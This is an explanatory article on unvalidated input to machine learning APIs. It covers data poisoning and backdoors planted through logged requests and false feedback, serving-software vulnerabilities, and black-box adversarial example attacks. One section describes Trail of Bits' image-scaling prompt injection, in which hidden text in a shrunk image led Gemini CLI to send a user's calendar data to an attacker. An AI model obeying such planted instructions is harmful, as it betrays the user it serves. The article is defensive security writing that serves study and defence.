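# Unvalidated input to machine learning APIs and the danger of retraining on stored requests

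## How a request reaches a model and can end up in its training data

A machine learning API lets other programs send data to a trained model over a network and receive the model's output. The network address that accepts these requests is called an endpoint. Spam filters, fraud detectors, translation services and chatbots commonly work this way, and many take requests from people their operators don't know. Untrusted input is anything in a request, or in the feedback users give afterwards, that someone outside the operator's control can choose.

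Many operators also store requests and train later versions of the model on them. A hostile request can then do harm twice, once when the model or the software around it processes the request and again when the stored copy becomes training data. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) date the first attacks on training data to 2006, against software that generated signatures for detecting computer worms, and to 2008, against spam filters.

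The whole path is still easiest to follow with email. A company might run a mail-classification endpoint where anyone can open an account, submit a message and get back "spam" or "not spam". Small mail providers use the service to sort their customers' mail, and a customer who finds a good message in the spam folder can press a "not spam" button, which sends a report to the company. An outsider can therefore send data to the company by opening an account, pressing the button, or emailing one of the providers' customers.

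### Training and prediction

*Rules of Machine Learning*, Zinkevich's guide to Google's engineering practice, defines the basic terms. An instance is the thing to classify, in this case a message. Its features are the properties the model uses, such as whether the message contains a given word. The label is the answer, and an instance with its label is an example. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the labels in a set of examples. Prediction applies those numbers, now fixed, to a new instance.

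A very simple spam filter gives every word a weight. To classify a message, it adds up the weights of the words present to get a score s, then converts s into a probability of spam, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). If p is above one half, it labels the message spam. The training program sets the weights by going through the examples one at a time. For each example, it adds η(y − p) to the weight of each word in the message, where y is 1 if the example is labeled spam and 0 if it is labeled not spam, and η is a small step size.

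Suppose the word "winner" has a weight of 2.2, η is 0.1, and a message contains no other word that matters. Then p is 0.90. A correct spam label raises the weight by only 0.01, because the model was already nearly right, while a false "not spam" label lowers it by 0.09. At this weight, one false label undoes about nine correct ones. If both kinds of label keep arriving, the weight settles where p equals the fraction of "winner" messages labeled spam, so an attacker who wants such messages to pass needs false labels on more than half of them. That might take a few dozen records for a rare word, but it takes many more for a common one.

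Modern neural networks have far more weights and much richer features, but training still fits them to whatever examples the operator supplies. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) points out that the usual assumption is that those examples represent the inputs the model will receive in use, and that an attacker who can write some of them breaks this assumption.

### From receipt to response

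A request first reaches the serving code, the software around the model that decodes and prepares requests and returns results. An outsider chooses what to send, how much, when and from which account. Operators cap the number of requests per account, but an account is not a reliable sign of a separate person. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), an overview by someone working on Google's defences against abuse, describes busy black markets in accounts and IP addresses, which rate limits helped to create. *Input threats*, guidance from the software-security organisation OWASP, also recommends a cap on total use, to slow attackers who spread their requests over many identities. Where reliable identities are missing, it suggests using IP addresses or device fingerprints, though an attacker can buy or vary those too.

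Decoding turns the received bytes into headers, text and attachments. The outsider chose all of those bytes, and a bug in the serving code can cause damage before the model runs. Input validation belongs at this point. It means checking a request against a stated definition of acceptable input before using it. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), a Microsoft guide to security reviews, tells reviewers to ask whether the team has defined a well-formed input for its model and what happens to inputs that do not fit.

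Next the serving code converts the decoded message into features such as word counts, links and the sender's domain. An outsider controls these only indirectly, through the content, but that can be enough to mislead the model. Bursztein describes a spammer who noticed that when the same multipart attachment appeared several times in an email, Gmail displayed only the last one. He added an invisible first part full of reputable domains so that the filter would be more likely to treat the email as legitimate. That message was an adversarial input, a well-formed input built to make a model give a wrong or unwanted output.

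At prediction, the weights and features are already set, so the outsider has nothing further to choose. But the outsider can learn from the response whether the last attempt succeeded and, if it includes a numerical score, how close the attempt came. Someone who can send a thousand variants of a message and read the verdict on each can search for one that passes. Bursztein therefore advises operators to delay feedback and withhold confidence values.

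### The log that becomes a dataset

After responding, the serving code usually logs the exchange. There are good security reasons to do this, and OWASP recommends recording inputs, outputs and the model version so that investigators can reconstruct an incident. The same log is a convenient source of training data. Documentation from Databricks, a large data-platform company, titled *Log requests and responses for serving endpoints (legacy)*, describes a table that holds the raw body of each request, the response, the time and the status code. Databricks offers the table both for debugging production problems and for creating "a training corpus", with jobs that automate the retraining. The hosting platform Oumi has logging on by default, and its *Inference logs* lists debugging failed requests and retraining on real traffic as two uses of the same records.

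When an operator reuses logged requests as training data, the records stay the same, but the operator now implicitly trusts them. An engineer investigating an attack wants the log to contain the hostile request byte for byte, whereas a training set should contain it only if somebody has recognised it as hostile and labelled it so. A single database query can turn the log into training data, and nobody has to review that query as a security decision.

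For some endpoints, requests that end in an error may never be logged in the Databricks table. A malformed message that the serving code rejects may therefore be left out, while a well-formed hostile one is stored. The table also has a column for the requester, which records part of the data's provenance (who supplied it, when, and by what route). In the mail example, however, the requester is usually the mail provider. The spammer who wrote the message appears only in headers that the spammer may have forged.

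Operators still have a good engineering reason to reuse logs. Zinkevich recommends saving the features computed at serving time and training on those, because features recomputed later often differ from the ones the live model used. When YouTube's home page switched to this method, quality improved significantly and the code became simpler. Marshall and colleagues want security reviewers to examine the stores of training data and ask directly whether the team trains on user-supplied inputs, but they do not tell teams to stop doing so. The security blog Shostack + Friends questioned whether this changed how to view trust boundaries, since a competent review should track all of them anyway. They disagree about whether the advice is new, but neither suggests leaving this boundary unguarded.

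### Who supplies the labels

A logged message needs a trustworthy label before it can become a training example. Operators have three main ways to get one, and outsiders can influence each in a different way.

User reports are the most exposed to manipulation. A spammer can open accounts with an email provider, send spam to them and mark it "not spam", which gives the spammer control over the message, label, timing and account. Organised groups have done much the same to Gmail. Honest reports are also noisy. *Challenges faced while training an AI to combat abuse*, a post on Google's anti-abuse work, says that countless Gmail users mark mailing lists they signed up for as spam. Reports also cover a skewed sample, since people mostly mark as spam what the filter let through. Zinkevich suggests exempting a random 1% of traffic from filtering and training on that. A filter that used to block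 75% of bad mail would still block at least 74%. This corrects the sampling, but the labels may still come from users.

The operator can label stored requests for free by using the model's earlier answers as labels, or by copying the label of a known spam message to similar messages. Outsiders don't write these labels directly, but if one gets an adversarial input past the filter, the system stores it as an example of good mail. The next round of training then includes that mistake.

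Paid reviewers are the hardest to influence. An outsider can choose what they read but cannot set their labels without joining the crowdsourcing platform that hires them. An attacker can still poison the data by controlling the content of training records but not their labels, which Vassilev and colleagues call clean-label poisoning. Paying reviewers to read everything would also cost too much, and deceptive text sometimes fools them.

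Matching a stored request to its label can also depend on untrusted input. Databricks' retired guide *Inference tables for monitoring and debugging models* describes an optional identifier that callers can send with each request and the operator can later use to match the request to its correct label. Unless the operator checks for duplicates, a caller who reused an identifier could attach one request's label to another.

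Chatbots also collect feedback through ratings of their answers. Preference tuning trains a language model to favour responses that people rated well over those they rated badly, so an outsider's ratings can influence how the model writes.

### Selection, retraining and release

The operator now selects which labelled records to train on. The poisoning rate is the share of training records that the attacker supplied, and it depends on this selection as well as on the attacker's effort. If the company stores a million messages in a month, 1,000 of them from an attacker, and trains on them all, the rate is 0.1%. But the company might train only on the 20,000 messages that users reported, because corrections seem the most informative. The attacker could guess this rule and report all 1,000 of his own messages, which would make the rate 5%.

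Operators can add checks before and after retraining. Quarantine keeps stored records out of the training data until they pass set checks, and sanitisation removes suspected poison from a dataset before training. After retraining, the operator can test the new model on a golden dataset, a protected set of examples with known answers that every new model must handle correctly before release. The released model then answers new requests, which are also logged, and the stored requests, outputs and feedback are used to update the model again. This cycle is called the retraining loop.

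The speed of retraining varies. Some operators retrain every month or quarter and examine each version before it goes live, while others update almost continuously. Zinkevich says that learned spam models need updating daily or faster, and the post on Google's anti-abuse work reports that 97% of the malicious attachments Gmail blocked on a given day differed from those it had blocked the day before. Google's *Production ML systems* explains that developers have ample opportunity to verify a model before use if they train it only once, whereas frequent training requires constant monitoring and a way to roll back to an earlier version. Fast retraining also lets an attacker see within hours whether a batch of false reports worked, and adjust the next one.

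*Machine learning principles*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), defines "continual learning" broadly, to include any case in which data collected during operation affects the model's behaviour. Retraining a model every quarter on logged mail therefore counts. The NCSC acknowledges that such learning can improve security by keeping the model current and giving attackers a moving target. But it also lets possibly untrusted sources change the model's behaviour, and the NCSC advises treating each retrained model as a new one. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Releases New AI Security Guidance*, that could mean reassessing the security of the fastest-updating systems several times a day.

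### Harm now and harm later

An adversarial input causes harm at prediction time and leaves the model unchanged. For example, one spam message reaches one inbox. To repeat the attack, the sender has to send another message each time.

Data poisoning means placing chosen records in training data to change how the trained model behaves. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023) counts corrupting user feedback as poisoning, which covers misuse of the "not spam" button. Poisoning can affect mail the attacker never touched, and its effects can last until the operator replaces or repairs the model. *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (Xiong, Buffett and colleagues, 2021) lists retraining as a point of attack separate from the original training set.

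Some poisoners only want to make the model worse overall, while others want it to misjudge a few particular messages. Model skewing shifts a classifier's boundary between acceptable and unacceptable inputs, as the false labels on "winner" did. A backdoor is behaviour planted by poisoning that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. To plant one in the mail filter, an attacker might submit hundreds of messages containing an odd phrase, get them all labelled "not spam", and wait for the next release. The filter would still sort ordinary mail correctly, so tests on ordinary mail wouldn't reveal the backdoor, but spam containing the phrase would get through.

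Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both the training data and the later inputs. An endpoint that retrains on its own requests can give an attacker both, because the same account can submit the poisoned data before retraining and the trigger afterward.

### Four views of the weakness

People who accept all of this still disagree about where the main weakness lies.

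- **Missing input checks.** Operators have neglected ordinary input validation, and an endpoint that enforced a strict definition of acceptable requests would prevent much of the damage.
- **The model itself.** A message can satisfy every check on its form and still draw the wrong answer, so the fault lies in how models respond to valid input.
- **The retraining loop.** Bad answers to single requests matter less than the operator's decision to let strangers' requests shape the answers that everyone else gets.
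- **A manageable risk.** Learning from users is worth its dangers, provided operators limit each user's influence, test new models before release and can undo a bad update.

The last two views differ most directly on how much data an attacker must control. If a handful of records is enough, limiting each user's share of the data offers little protection. It also matters whether operators can catch poisoned records before training, catch a poisoned model before release, or repair one afterwards. The argument over input checks and models is also about whether hostile input that exploits no bug in the code counts as a vulnerability and, if it does, who is responsible for fixing it.

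## The case that ordinary input validation is what is missing

People who blame missing input checks point out that a model server is an ordinary network program. It unpacks archives, decodes images, reserves memory and fetches files from web addresses, all using data supplied by strangers. Programmers have made mistakes in each of these jobs for decades, and most have known fixes. A security engineer will recognise nearly all the published flaws in AI serving software.

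Many of these servers are also easy to reach. *InferD* (2026), a paper about decoy AI servers that record attacks, cites a study of 320,102 language-model services open to the internet, which found that many lacked authentication. The paper attributes this more to developers who assume a trusted network and leave the operator to provide one than to careless operators. Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer, accepts connections only from the same machine by default, but its documented setup for several users opens it to every network the machine is on.

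### A malformed tensor in vLLM

In November 2025 the maintainers of vLLM, a widely used open-source server for language models, disclosed a flaw listed as CVE-2025-62164 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. It is a good test case because the advisory shows exactly what the code checked and what it missed.

Normally a caller sends text, and the server splits it into tokens and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. vLLM's *Prompt Embedding Inputs* describes how callers can skip those steps and send the embeddings directly, as a table with one row per token. The caller sends the table as a saved tensor, the machine learning library PyTorch's term for an array of numbers. The server then has to turn the bytes it receives back into a tensor in memory, which is called deserialisation.

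PyTorch can store a tensor in dense form, with every number written out, or in sparse form, which lists only the non-zero numbers, their positions, and the tensor's shape. To convert a sparse tensor to dense form, PyTorch reserves enough memory for the declared shape and copies each number to its position. Suppose the shape is 10 rows by 4,096 columns, but one number's listed position is in row 5,000. Unless the program checks positions against the shape, it will write that number far outside the reserved memory, overwriting whatever is there.

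The vLLM code did some validation. The advisory reproduced in CIRCL's *vLLM deserialization vulnerability leading to DoS and potential RCE* (2025) shows that the code checked the text encoding, used a restricted loading mode meant to stop saved files from running code, and confirmed that the result was a tensor of an accepted number type. It didn't check the positions. PyTorch can check them, but doesn't by default.

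The flaw affected versions from 0.10.2 up to but not including 0.11.1 and had a severity score of 8.8 out of 10, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-62164* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database. NVD's *CVE-2025-62164*, the US government's record, lists four classes of weakness, none of them specific to machine learning: improper input validation, deserialisation of untrusted data, out-of-bounds write, and "write-what-where", in which the attacker chooses both a value and where to write it.

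It is less clear who could exploit the flaw and how far they could get. The 8.8 score is based on an attacker with at least a basic account. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-62164* describes the route as unauthenticated, although Red Hat's own score, like the others, is based on an attacker with an account. The difference hardly matters for a mail-classification service where anyone can open an account. A bad tensor could crash the server, but the advisory lists running the attacker's code only as a potential result. If the code did run, the attacker might also be able to alter stored requests before anyone trained on them.

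### A fix that needed several attempts

Version 0.11.1 stopped the attack by disabling embedding inputs by default. In January 2026 the maintainers conceded, in vLLM's *Missing validation of multimodal embeddings leading to DoS and potential RCE* (2026), that this was "not sufficient", because operators who enabled them were still exposed. They also dated PyTorch's default of leaving the check off to around version 2.0, whereas the original advisory had attributed it to a change in version 2.8.0. If the later account is right, the check had been off for as long as vLLM had offered the feature.

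NVD's *CVE-2026-56340* (2026) lists 0.13.0 as the first version to include the missing validation. The government analysts who scored this follow-up record assumed that an attacker needed no account, but they counted only loss of service, not theft or alteration of data. Their assessment of the harm is milder than the one behind the original score of 8.8.

The check then turned out to be one that could fail when the server loaded several embeddings from one chat request at the same time. PyTorch controls the check with a single switch for the whole program. Each load turned the switch on and afterwards restored the earlier setting, so one load could finish and turn the check off while another still needed it. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-73557* (2026), the flaw was disclosed in August 2026 and fixed in version 0.26.0.

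A tensor can also do damage when every position in it is valid. The documentation for vLLM's tensor-loading code describes a 2.6 KB payload that declares a shape of 30,000 by 30,000. Its dense version would hold 900 million four-byte numbers and take up 3.4 GiB. The code now calculates the declared size before reserving memory and rejects anything over a limit. It does a similar check on compressed files, because a few megabytes of compressed zeros can unpack into many gigabytes.

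All of these repairs are ordinary engineering, as the input-validation view would predict. But the maintainers already knew about the flaw and still took about nine months to make the check effective. They also missed a related case. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2019* (2026) describes vLLM code that checked how many dimensions an embedding had but not the size of each one, so a caller could crash the engine by sending an embedding of the wrong shape. The project still advises operators to enable prompt embeddings only for trusted users.

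### Similar mistakes in other serving software

Some of the flaws disclosed in 2026 resulted from a single unchecked number. llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary hardware, took one parameter from the request without checking that it was zero or more. A negative value reversed a memory range and caused writes outside it. OSV's *CVE-2026-21869* (2026) scores this flaw, which one comparison would have prevented, at 8.8. The llama.cpp component that spreads a model over several machines also skipped all its bounds checks when one field was zero, as NVD's *CVE-2026-34159* records. After the maintainers fixed that, Faisal (2026), in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers*, reported another flaw in the same component in late November, scored at 9.8, in which a tensor with no elements skipped the check.

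Other flaws involved limits that were missing or applied too late. vLLM had a 25 MB limit on audio uploads, but it read the whole file into memory before checking its size, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-55646* (2026). NVD's *CVE-2026-5497* describes how vLLM set no limit on the number of frames in some video requests. *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0* (Ferris, 2026) reports another way to exhaust a server's memory without logging in, through vLLM's support for one family of vision models.

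SGLang, another open-source model server, had a more basic problem, because it accepted data in Python's pickle format. A pickle file contains an object's data and instructions for rebuilding the object. Python carries out those instructions when it loads the file, so whoever writes the file can run code on the machine that opens it. In March 2026 CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, advised projects to use more limited formats such as JSON or msgpack. SGLang's developers had also tried to make pickle safe by blocking a list of dangerous functions, but CERT/CC reported in July that the list was incomplete and that attackers could get round it. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) also describes an upload whose file name contained the symbols for "go up one folder", which let the sender write files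 anywhere the server could.

One of the March flaws suggests that saved requests can be dangerous to read, even before anyone trains on them. SGLang included a script that replayed saved requests after a crash and loaded them with pickle. An attacker who could plant a file in the crash folder could run code on the computer of the engineer investigating the crash. CERT/CC considered the flaw unlikely to affect many systems but serious where it did.

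Most of these are disclosed flaws with no public record of victims. Ray, a system for spreading machine learning work over many computers, is an exception. Its developers tried to block requests from web browsers by rejecting any whose browser-name header began with "Mozilla", but Firefox and Safari could get past this check. The developers had relied on the header, which is untrusted input, to identify the caller. According to SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026), attackers were exploiting the flaw in August, and US federal agencies had three days to fix it.

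An operator can also leave a server exposed without any bug in the software. vLLM's *Security* lists endpoints that need no password even when the operator has set one, including an endpoint that replaces the model's weights. An attacker who can reach that endpoint doesn't need to poison any training data. The maintainers recommend placing another server in front of vLLM that passes on only requests to the endpoints meant for the public.

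Checks on individual requests can't find every flaw in serving code. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, tested vLLM and SGLang with combinations of valid requests, varying their timing, overlap and cancellation. They found 15 potential vulnerabilities, 10 of which the developers have confirmed. In one, the server reused saved calculations from one user's request while answering another's, and the second user got a wrong answer containing a value from the first request. In another, a valid request made other users wait 1,361 times as long for a first word, then stalled them completely. Developers can fix these bugs, but no rule about what a request may contain would have caught them. If an operator stored the contaminated answer and trained on it, the dataset would pair an innocent user's request with a wrong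 answer.

### How one record can change the others

Security researchers argued well before chatbots that machine learning code should be treated as attackable software. In *Summoning Demons*, Stevens, Hong and colleagues (2017) looked for bugs that would let an outsider change a model's results. They found seven and could exploit all but one. Three were in OpenCV, a computer vision library; two were in Malheur, which groups malicious programs by behaviour; one was in scikit-learn, a general machine learning library; and one was in libarchive, which Malheur used to open compressed files.

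Stevens and colleagues adapted fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of altered inputs until something breaks. Fuzzing tools normally detect crashes, but a wrong answer doesn't cause one, so they added a line to a face-detection program that crashed it whenever it found no face, and hid the ordinary crashes from the tool. They started with a photo of a person, and after 10.1 million variations the tool produced an image that Google Photos displayed correctly but OpenCV rendered incorrectly, so the detector found no face. This attack depended only on the bug in the image code, whereas an adversarial input usually has to be tailored to the model it targets.

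The Malheur bug matters most for training. Before a program trains on records or groups them, it usually turns them into a table of numbers called a feature matrix, with one row per record. The rows sit near each other in memory. Malheur wrote to a position that depended on the contents of an uploaded file, without properly checking that position. A crafted file could therefore make the program write past that file's data and into the features of files other people had supplied.

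In the mail example, an attacker limited to false "not spam" reports controls only the records he submits. If he sends one message in a million, the poisoning rate is 0.0001%. A memory bug in the code that prepares the training table could let that same message change thousands of other rows. The company's records would still attribute those rows to honest customers, so limiting each customer's share of the data would not help. Stevens and colleagues simplified their demonstration by turning off the operating system's memory randomization, so a real attacker would have needed a second flaw to find the right place to write. The maintainers have since fixed the bug.

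The scikit-learn bug was less obvious. When a programmer didn't specify what type of number a table held, the underlying library inferred one, and a mixture of types with very large values could lose precision and change the trained model considerably. Declaring the type in advance makes this inference unnecessary.

As a simple defence, Stevens and colleagues also tried opening every image with a separate library, PIL, and discarding any that failed. Of 3,197 images that crashed OpenCV, only 7 (about 0.22%) passed, which is a good result for a few lines of code. But the images that hid a face also passed, because they were correctly formed.

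A check like this can itself create a vulnerability. vLLM also opened images with PIL, and when an image was invalid, it sent the caller PIL's error message, which included a memory address. NVD's *CVE-2026-22778* explains that this cut the number of guesses an attacker needed to find the right place in memory from four billion to about eight. Combined with a flaw in a JPEG 2000 decoder, the leak let an attacker run commands on the server. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026), a link to a malicious video was enough to carry out the attack, and vLLM's default installation had no authentication.

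### Checking one image and using another

A check is only useful if the model receives the same input that was checked. Bursztein's spammer exploited a mismatch of this kind with an email containing parts that the filter read but Gmail didn't display. A mismatch can also occur with images, because many systems shrink a large image before passing it to a model.

Suppose a program shrinks an image from 4,000 by 4,000 pixels to 500 by 500 by copying one pixel from each 8-by-8 block and ignoring the other 63. An attacker who knows which pixels it copies can draw a second picture in them, and a person looking at the full image may see nothing odd. More elaborate methods blend several neighbouring pixels, but they give some much more weight than others, so an attacker can concentrate on the heavily weighted ones.

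Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) demonstrated this attack on real products. The security company's researchers first sent test patterns, such as checkerboards and circles, to work out how each system shrank images. They then adjusted dark areas of a harmless-looking picture so that written instructions appeared only when the picture was shrunk. Planting instructions in material that a model processes is usually called prompt injection. When a user gave the picture to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant, the model followed the hidden instructions and sent the user's calendar data to the attacker's email address. That demonstration depended on a setting that let the assistant use outside tools without asking first.

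Related attacks worked on Gemini's web interface, Google Assistant on an Android phone, the AI product Genspark and Google's Vertex AI Studio, which showed the user the full-size image while the model received the small one. Trail of Bits recommends limiting the dimensions of uploads instead of shrinking images, or at least showing the user exactly what the model will receive. But the researchers think a stronger defence is to require the user's confirmation before text in an image can trigger a sensitive action. Confirmation still helps if the user doesn't look at the preview.

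Retraining carries the same risk. If the mail company's reviewers look at full-size attachments while the training program uses small copies, a reviewer can correctly label the image on the screen and the model will learn that label for a different image. Image-scaling attacks began partly as a way to poison older vision systems. The company can prevent this by making the small copy once and giving the same copy to the model, the log and the reviewer.

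### A contract for the mail endpoint

Engineers who hold this view would write down what the endpoint accepts and reject everything else. Suppose a request to the mail classifier is a JSON object with three fields: an identifier, the arrival time, and the message. The limits below are illustrative.

| Rule | For the mail endpoint | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed fields | The three named fields and no others | Callers setting options meant for the operator |
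| Type | Text for the identifier and message, a whole number for the time | Lists or objects that the code can't handle safely |
| Length | An identifier of exactly 32 characters, never used before | Oversized values, and attaching one message's label to another |
| Range | A time within the past seven days | Negative or huge numbers that upset later calculations |
| Encoding | Valid UTF-8 for the JSON, decoded once | Two programs reading the same bytes differently |
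| Size | 10 MB on arrival, 50 MB unpacked, at most 50 attachments | Small files that expand until memory runs out |
| Safe formats | Plain text, HTML and a short list of image types, never pickle | Files that run code when opened |
| Rate | 60 requests a minute per account, plus a cap on the total | Flooding, and fast searches for a wording that passes |
| Compute | Two seconds and a fixed amount of memory per request | Valid messages that are very expensive to process |

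The server should count bytes as they arrive and stop at the size limit, since checking a file already in memory is too late. It should also refuse to fetch anything a message links to. Otherwise an outsider can use the server to request pages from the company's internal network, as SGLang's unchecked image links allowed. An endpoint that has to fetch files can keep a list of permitted sites, as vLLM recommends, and refuse redirects that lead elsewhere.

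Default limits are also worth checking. By default, vLLM allows up to 16,384 separate answers per request, though its maintainers suggest 64 or 128 for a public service. A value of zero disables several of its media limits, which could surprise an operator who expected zero to let nothing through.

When a request breaks a rule, the server should reject it rather than try to repair it. If the company cut overlong messages to the maximum length before classifying them, a spammer could put several pages of harmless text first and the advertisement at the end. The model would classify only the harmless part, but the recipient would get the whole message. If the log kept only the shortened version, the next round of training would include it as an example of good mail. The rejection should be a short, fixed message with no text from the underlying library, given what PIL's errors revealed.

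Rejecting every badly formed email would also reject plenty of legitimate messages that customers want to receive. The company can be completely strict about the JSON, which correctly written client software should always get right, and more tolerant about the message inside. If it can't parse a message, it can return "unable to classify", let the mail provider decide what to do, and hold the message in quarantine.

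A contract like this achieves more for some kinds of input than for others. A fraud detector that receives an amount, a currency and a date can put tight limits on all three. Almost any text is valid in an email, since people may write whatever they like to each other. A spam message containing "winner" can satisfy every rule in the table, and so can any rewording of it. Reports from the "not spam" button leave even less to check, because each needs only an identifier and a verdict, and false reports are as well formed as honest ones.

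## The case that valid input can still be hostile

People who think the flaw is in the model itself start from the fact that the mail classifier has to label every message that passes those checks and can get the label wrong. Training fits a rule to examples, and that rule never exactly matches the real difference between spam and good mail. A spammer can exploit the mismatch by writing spam that the rule labels as good mail.

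A stricter check wouldn't obviously help, because any check that could tell such a message from a legitimate one would itself be a better spam filter. OWASP extends the term "input validation" to include checking for input that differs greatly from the training data, even if it is well formed. That may catch strange messages, but an adversarial input is often an ordinary one with small changes. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) note in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* how hard it has proved to recognise a hostile input in isolation.

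### A small change in the right direction

Let f be a classifier and x an input that it labels correctly. Researchers call x′ = x + δ an adversarial example if f(x′) ≠ f(x) and the size of δ is at most some limit ε. A common measure of size is the largest change to any single number in the input. Under this measure, if an image's pixel values run from 0 to 1, ε = 0.05 lets the attacker shift each value by up to 5% of the full range. In a targeted attack, the attacker also chooses which wrong label the model must give.

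Suppose the mail filter uses only two features, both scaled from 0 to 1. The first, x₁, measures how much sales language a message contains, and the second, x₂, is the share of its links that lead to reputable domains. The filter computes

s = 4x₁ − 3x₂ − 0.5

and labels the message spam if s is above zero, which is the same as a spam probability above one half. A message with x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4 scores 2.4 − 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7, a probability of 0.67, so the filter blocks it. The spammer then tones down the language and adds some respectable links, moving each feature by 0.15. The new score is 4(0.45) − 3(0.55) − 0.5 = −0.35, a probability of 0.41, and the message gets through.

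This works because the spammer moved each feature against the sign of its weight. Moving each feature by ε this way lowers the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, here 7ε, so any ε above 0.1 would have been enough. If he had raised both features by 0.15, the effects would mostly have cancelled and the score would have risen slightly.

With more inputs, the changes can be much smaller. A colour photo of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers. If each number's weight has a magnitude of 0.01, changing every number by 0.001 in the right direction moves the score by 1.5. Random changes of the same size would typically move it by about 0.004. A model can therefore handle random noise well and still fail on a change that nobody would notice in the picture.

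Anyone who has a neural network model can compute its gradient, which lists how fast the model's error rises as each input number increases. A standard attack, the fast gradient sign method, adds a small amount ε to every number with a positive gradient and subtracts ε from every number with a negative one. CERT/CC has published a note treating this as a weakness of gradient-trained classifiers in general.

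The Gmail spammer who put reputable domains in a hidden first attachment was in effect raising x₂. In the two-feature filter, raising x₂ from 0.4 to 0.9 takes the score from 0.7 to −0.8 without changing the sales pitch. Bursztein classes the trick as a form of keyword stuffing. The change wasn't small, but the recipient never saw it, which matters more to a spammer than keeping the change within ε. Gmail makes such tricks harder by combining a reputation system, a large linear classifier, a neural network and other methods, so a message has to get past all of them. Bursztein also describes underground services that help criminals by testing a malicious file against every antivirus product, and others that disguise the file and offer a warranty.

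### Searching with nothing but the answers

An attacker outside the company doesn't have the model's weights, so can't compute its gradient. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) got round this by training their own substitute model. They sent 100 to 150 images of handwritten digits to the target service and trained the substitute on the images and the labels it returned. For each image, they then found the direction in which the substitute's answer changed fastest, made a new image one step in that direction, and sent the new image for labelling too. Each round doubled the set, so six rounds starting from 100 images took 6,400 labels.

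Finally, they built adversarial examples against the substitute and sent them to the target. Most also fooled the target, because models trained for the same task tend to learn similar decision boundaries. This worked even with an inaccurate substitute. One that started from digits drawn on a laptop trackpad classified only 67% of test digits correctly, but 78.72% of the examples built with it fooled a neural network hosted by MetaMind, an online machine learning service. For a substitute that started from standard test images, the figure was 84.24%.

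These early demonstrations took place under easy conditions. The researchers had trained the target classifiers themselves, on services run by MetaMind, Amazon and Google, and they allowed large changes (ε = 0.3). A companion paper, *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), concluded that the results "call for some validation of inputs" and described this as an open problem. People who blame missing input checks could quote that in their favour, but the validation would have to recognise a well-formed picture of a digit as hostile, which no rule about types, lengths or ranges can do.

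The other way to search is to estimate the gradient from the scores a service returns. Suppose the two-feature mail filter reports its spam probability to four decimal places. The original message gets 0.6682. A copy with x₁ raised by 0.01 gets 0.6770, and a copy with x₂ raised by 0.01 gets 0.6615. The differences, +0.0088 and −0.0067, are in roughly the same 4 to 3 ratio as the hidden weights, so the spammer has learned from three queries which way to move each feature and which one matters more.

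Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, calculate that testing every number in a 299 by 299 colour image this way would take 536,406 queries for one gradient. They instead changed the whole image at once, adding a random pattern to one copy and subtracting it from another, and compared the two scores. Averaging many such patterns, each weighted by the difference in scores, gives a usable estimate of the gradient. When they could see only labels, they sent many slightly noisy copies and used how often the wrong label persisted as a substitute for a score.

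They ran these tests on a research model trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photos in 1,000 categories. They also got Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service, to label a photo of skiers as a dog. They started with a picture of a dog and gradually blended in the skiers while keeping the dog label. They did this with a single image and didn't say how many queries it took.

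Later attacks on Google's service needed very few queries. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) used 20 substitute models to design the changes. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used only labels and no substitute models. Its attack starts with a pattern of small increases and decreases, computed without queries from the image's frequency statistics. It then flips the signs of whole patches and keeps the flips that bring the image closer to changing its label.

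| Attack | Target | What counted as success | Queries | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues, 2016 | Digit classifiers on Amazon and Google | Any wrong digit | 800 in total per service | 96.19% and 88.94% |
| Ilyas and colleagues, 2018 | Research model, all scores visible | A chosen wrong label | Median 11,550 per image | 99.2% |
| Same | Research model, top score visible | A chosen wrong label | Median 49,624 per image | 93.6% |
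| Same | Research model, labels only | A chosen wrong label | Median 2.7 million per image | 90% |
| *Surrogate Ensemble Search*, 2022 | Google Cloud Vision | Any change to the top label | Average 2.9 per image | 91% |
| Liu and colleagues, 2026 | Google Cloud Vision, labels only | Any wrong label | Median 21 per image | 100% |

The figures of 2.7 million queries and 21 aren't directly comparable, because forcing a chosen label is much harder than causing any mistake. With thousands of labels, some mistakes may also be harmless. For example, replacing "skiing" with "winter" at the top of the list would have counted as a success in the 2022 test. But a spam filter has only two labels, so any wrong answer about a spam message is the one the spammer wants.

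Liu and colleagues' results also varied by service. With the same limit on changes, their attack succeeded on every image against the image-tagging company Imagga, 90% of the time against Baidu and 75% against Tencent. The best earlier method succeeded 33% of the time against Tencent and 53% against Google.

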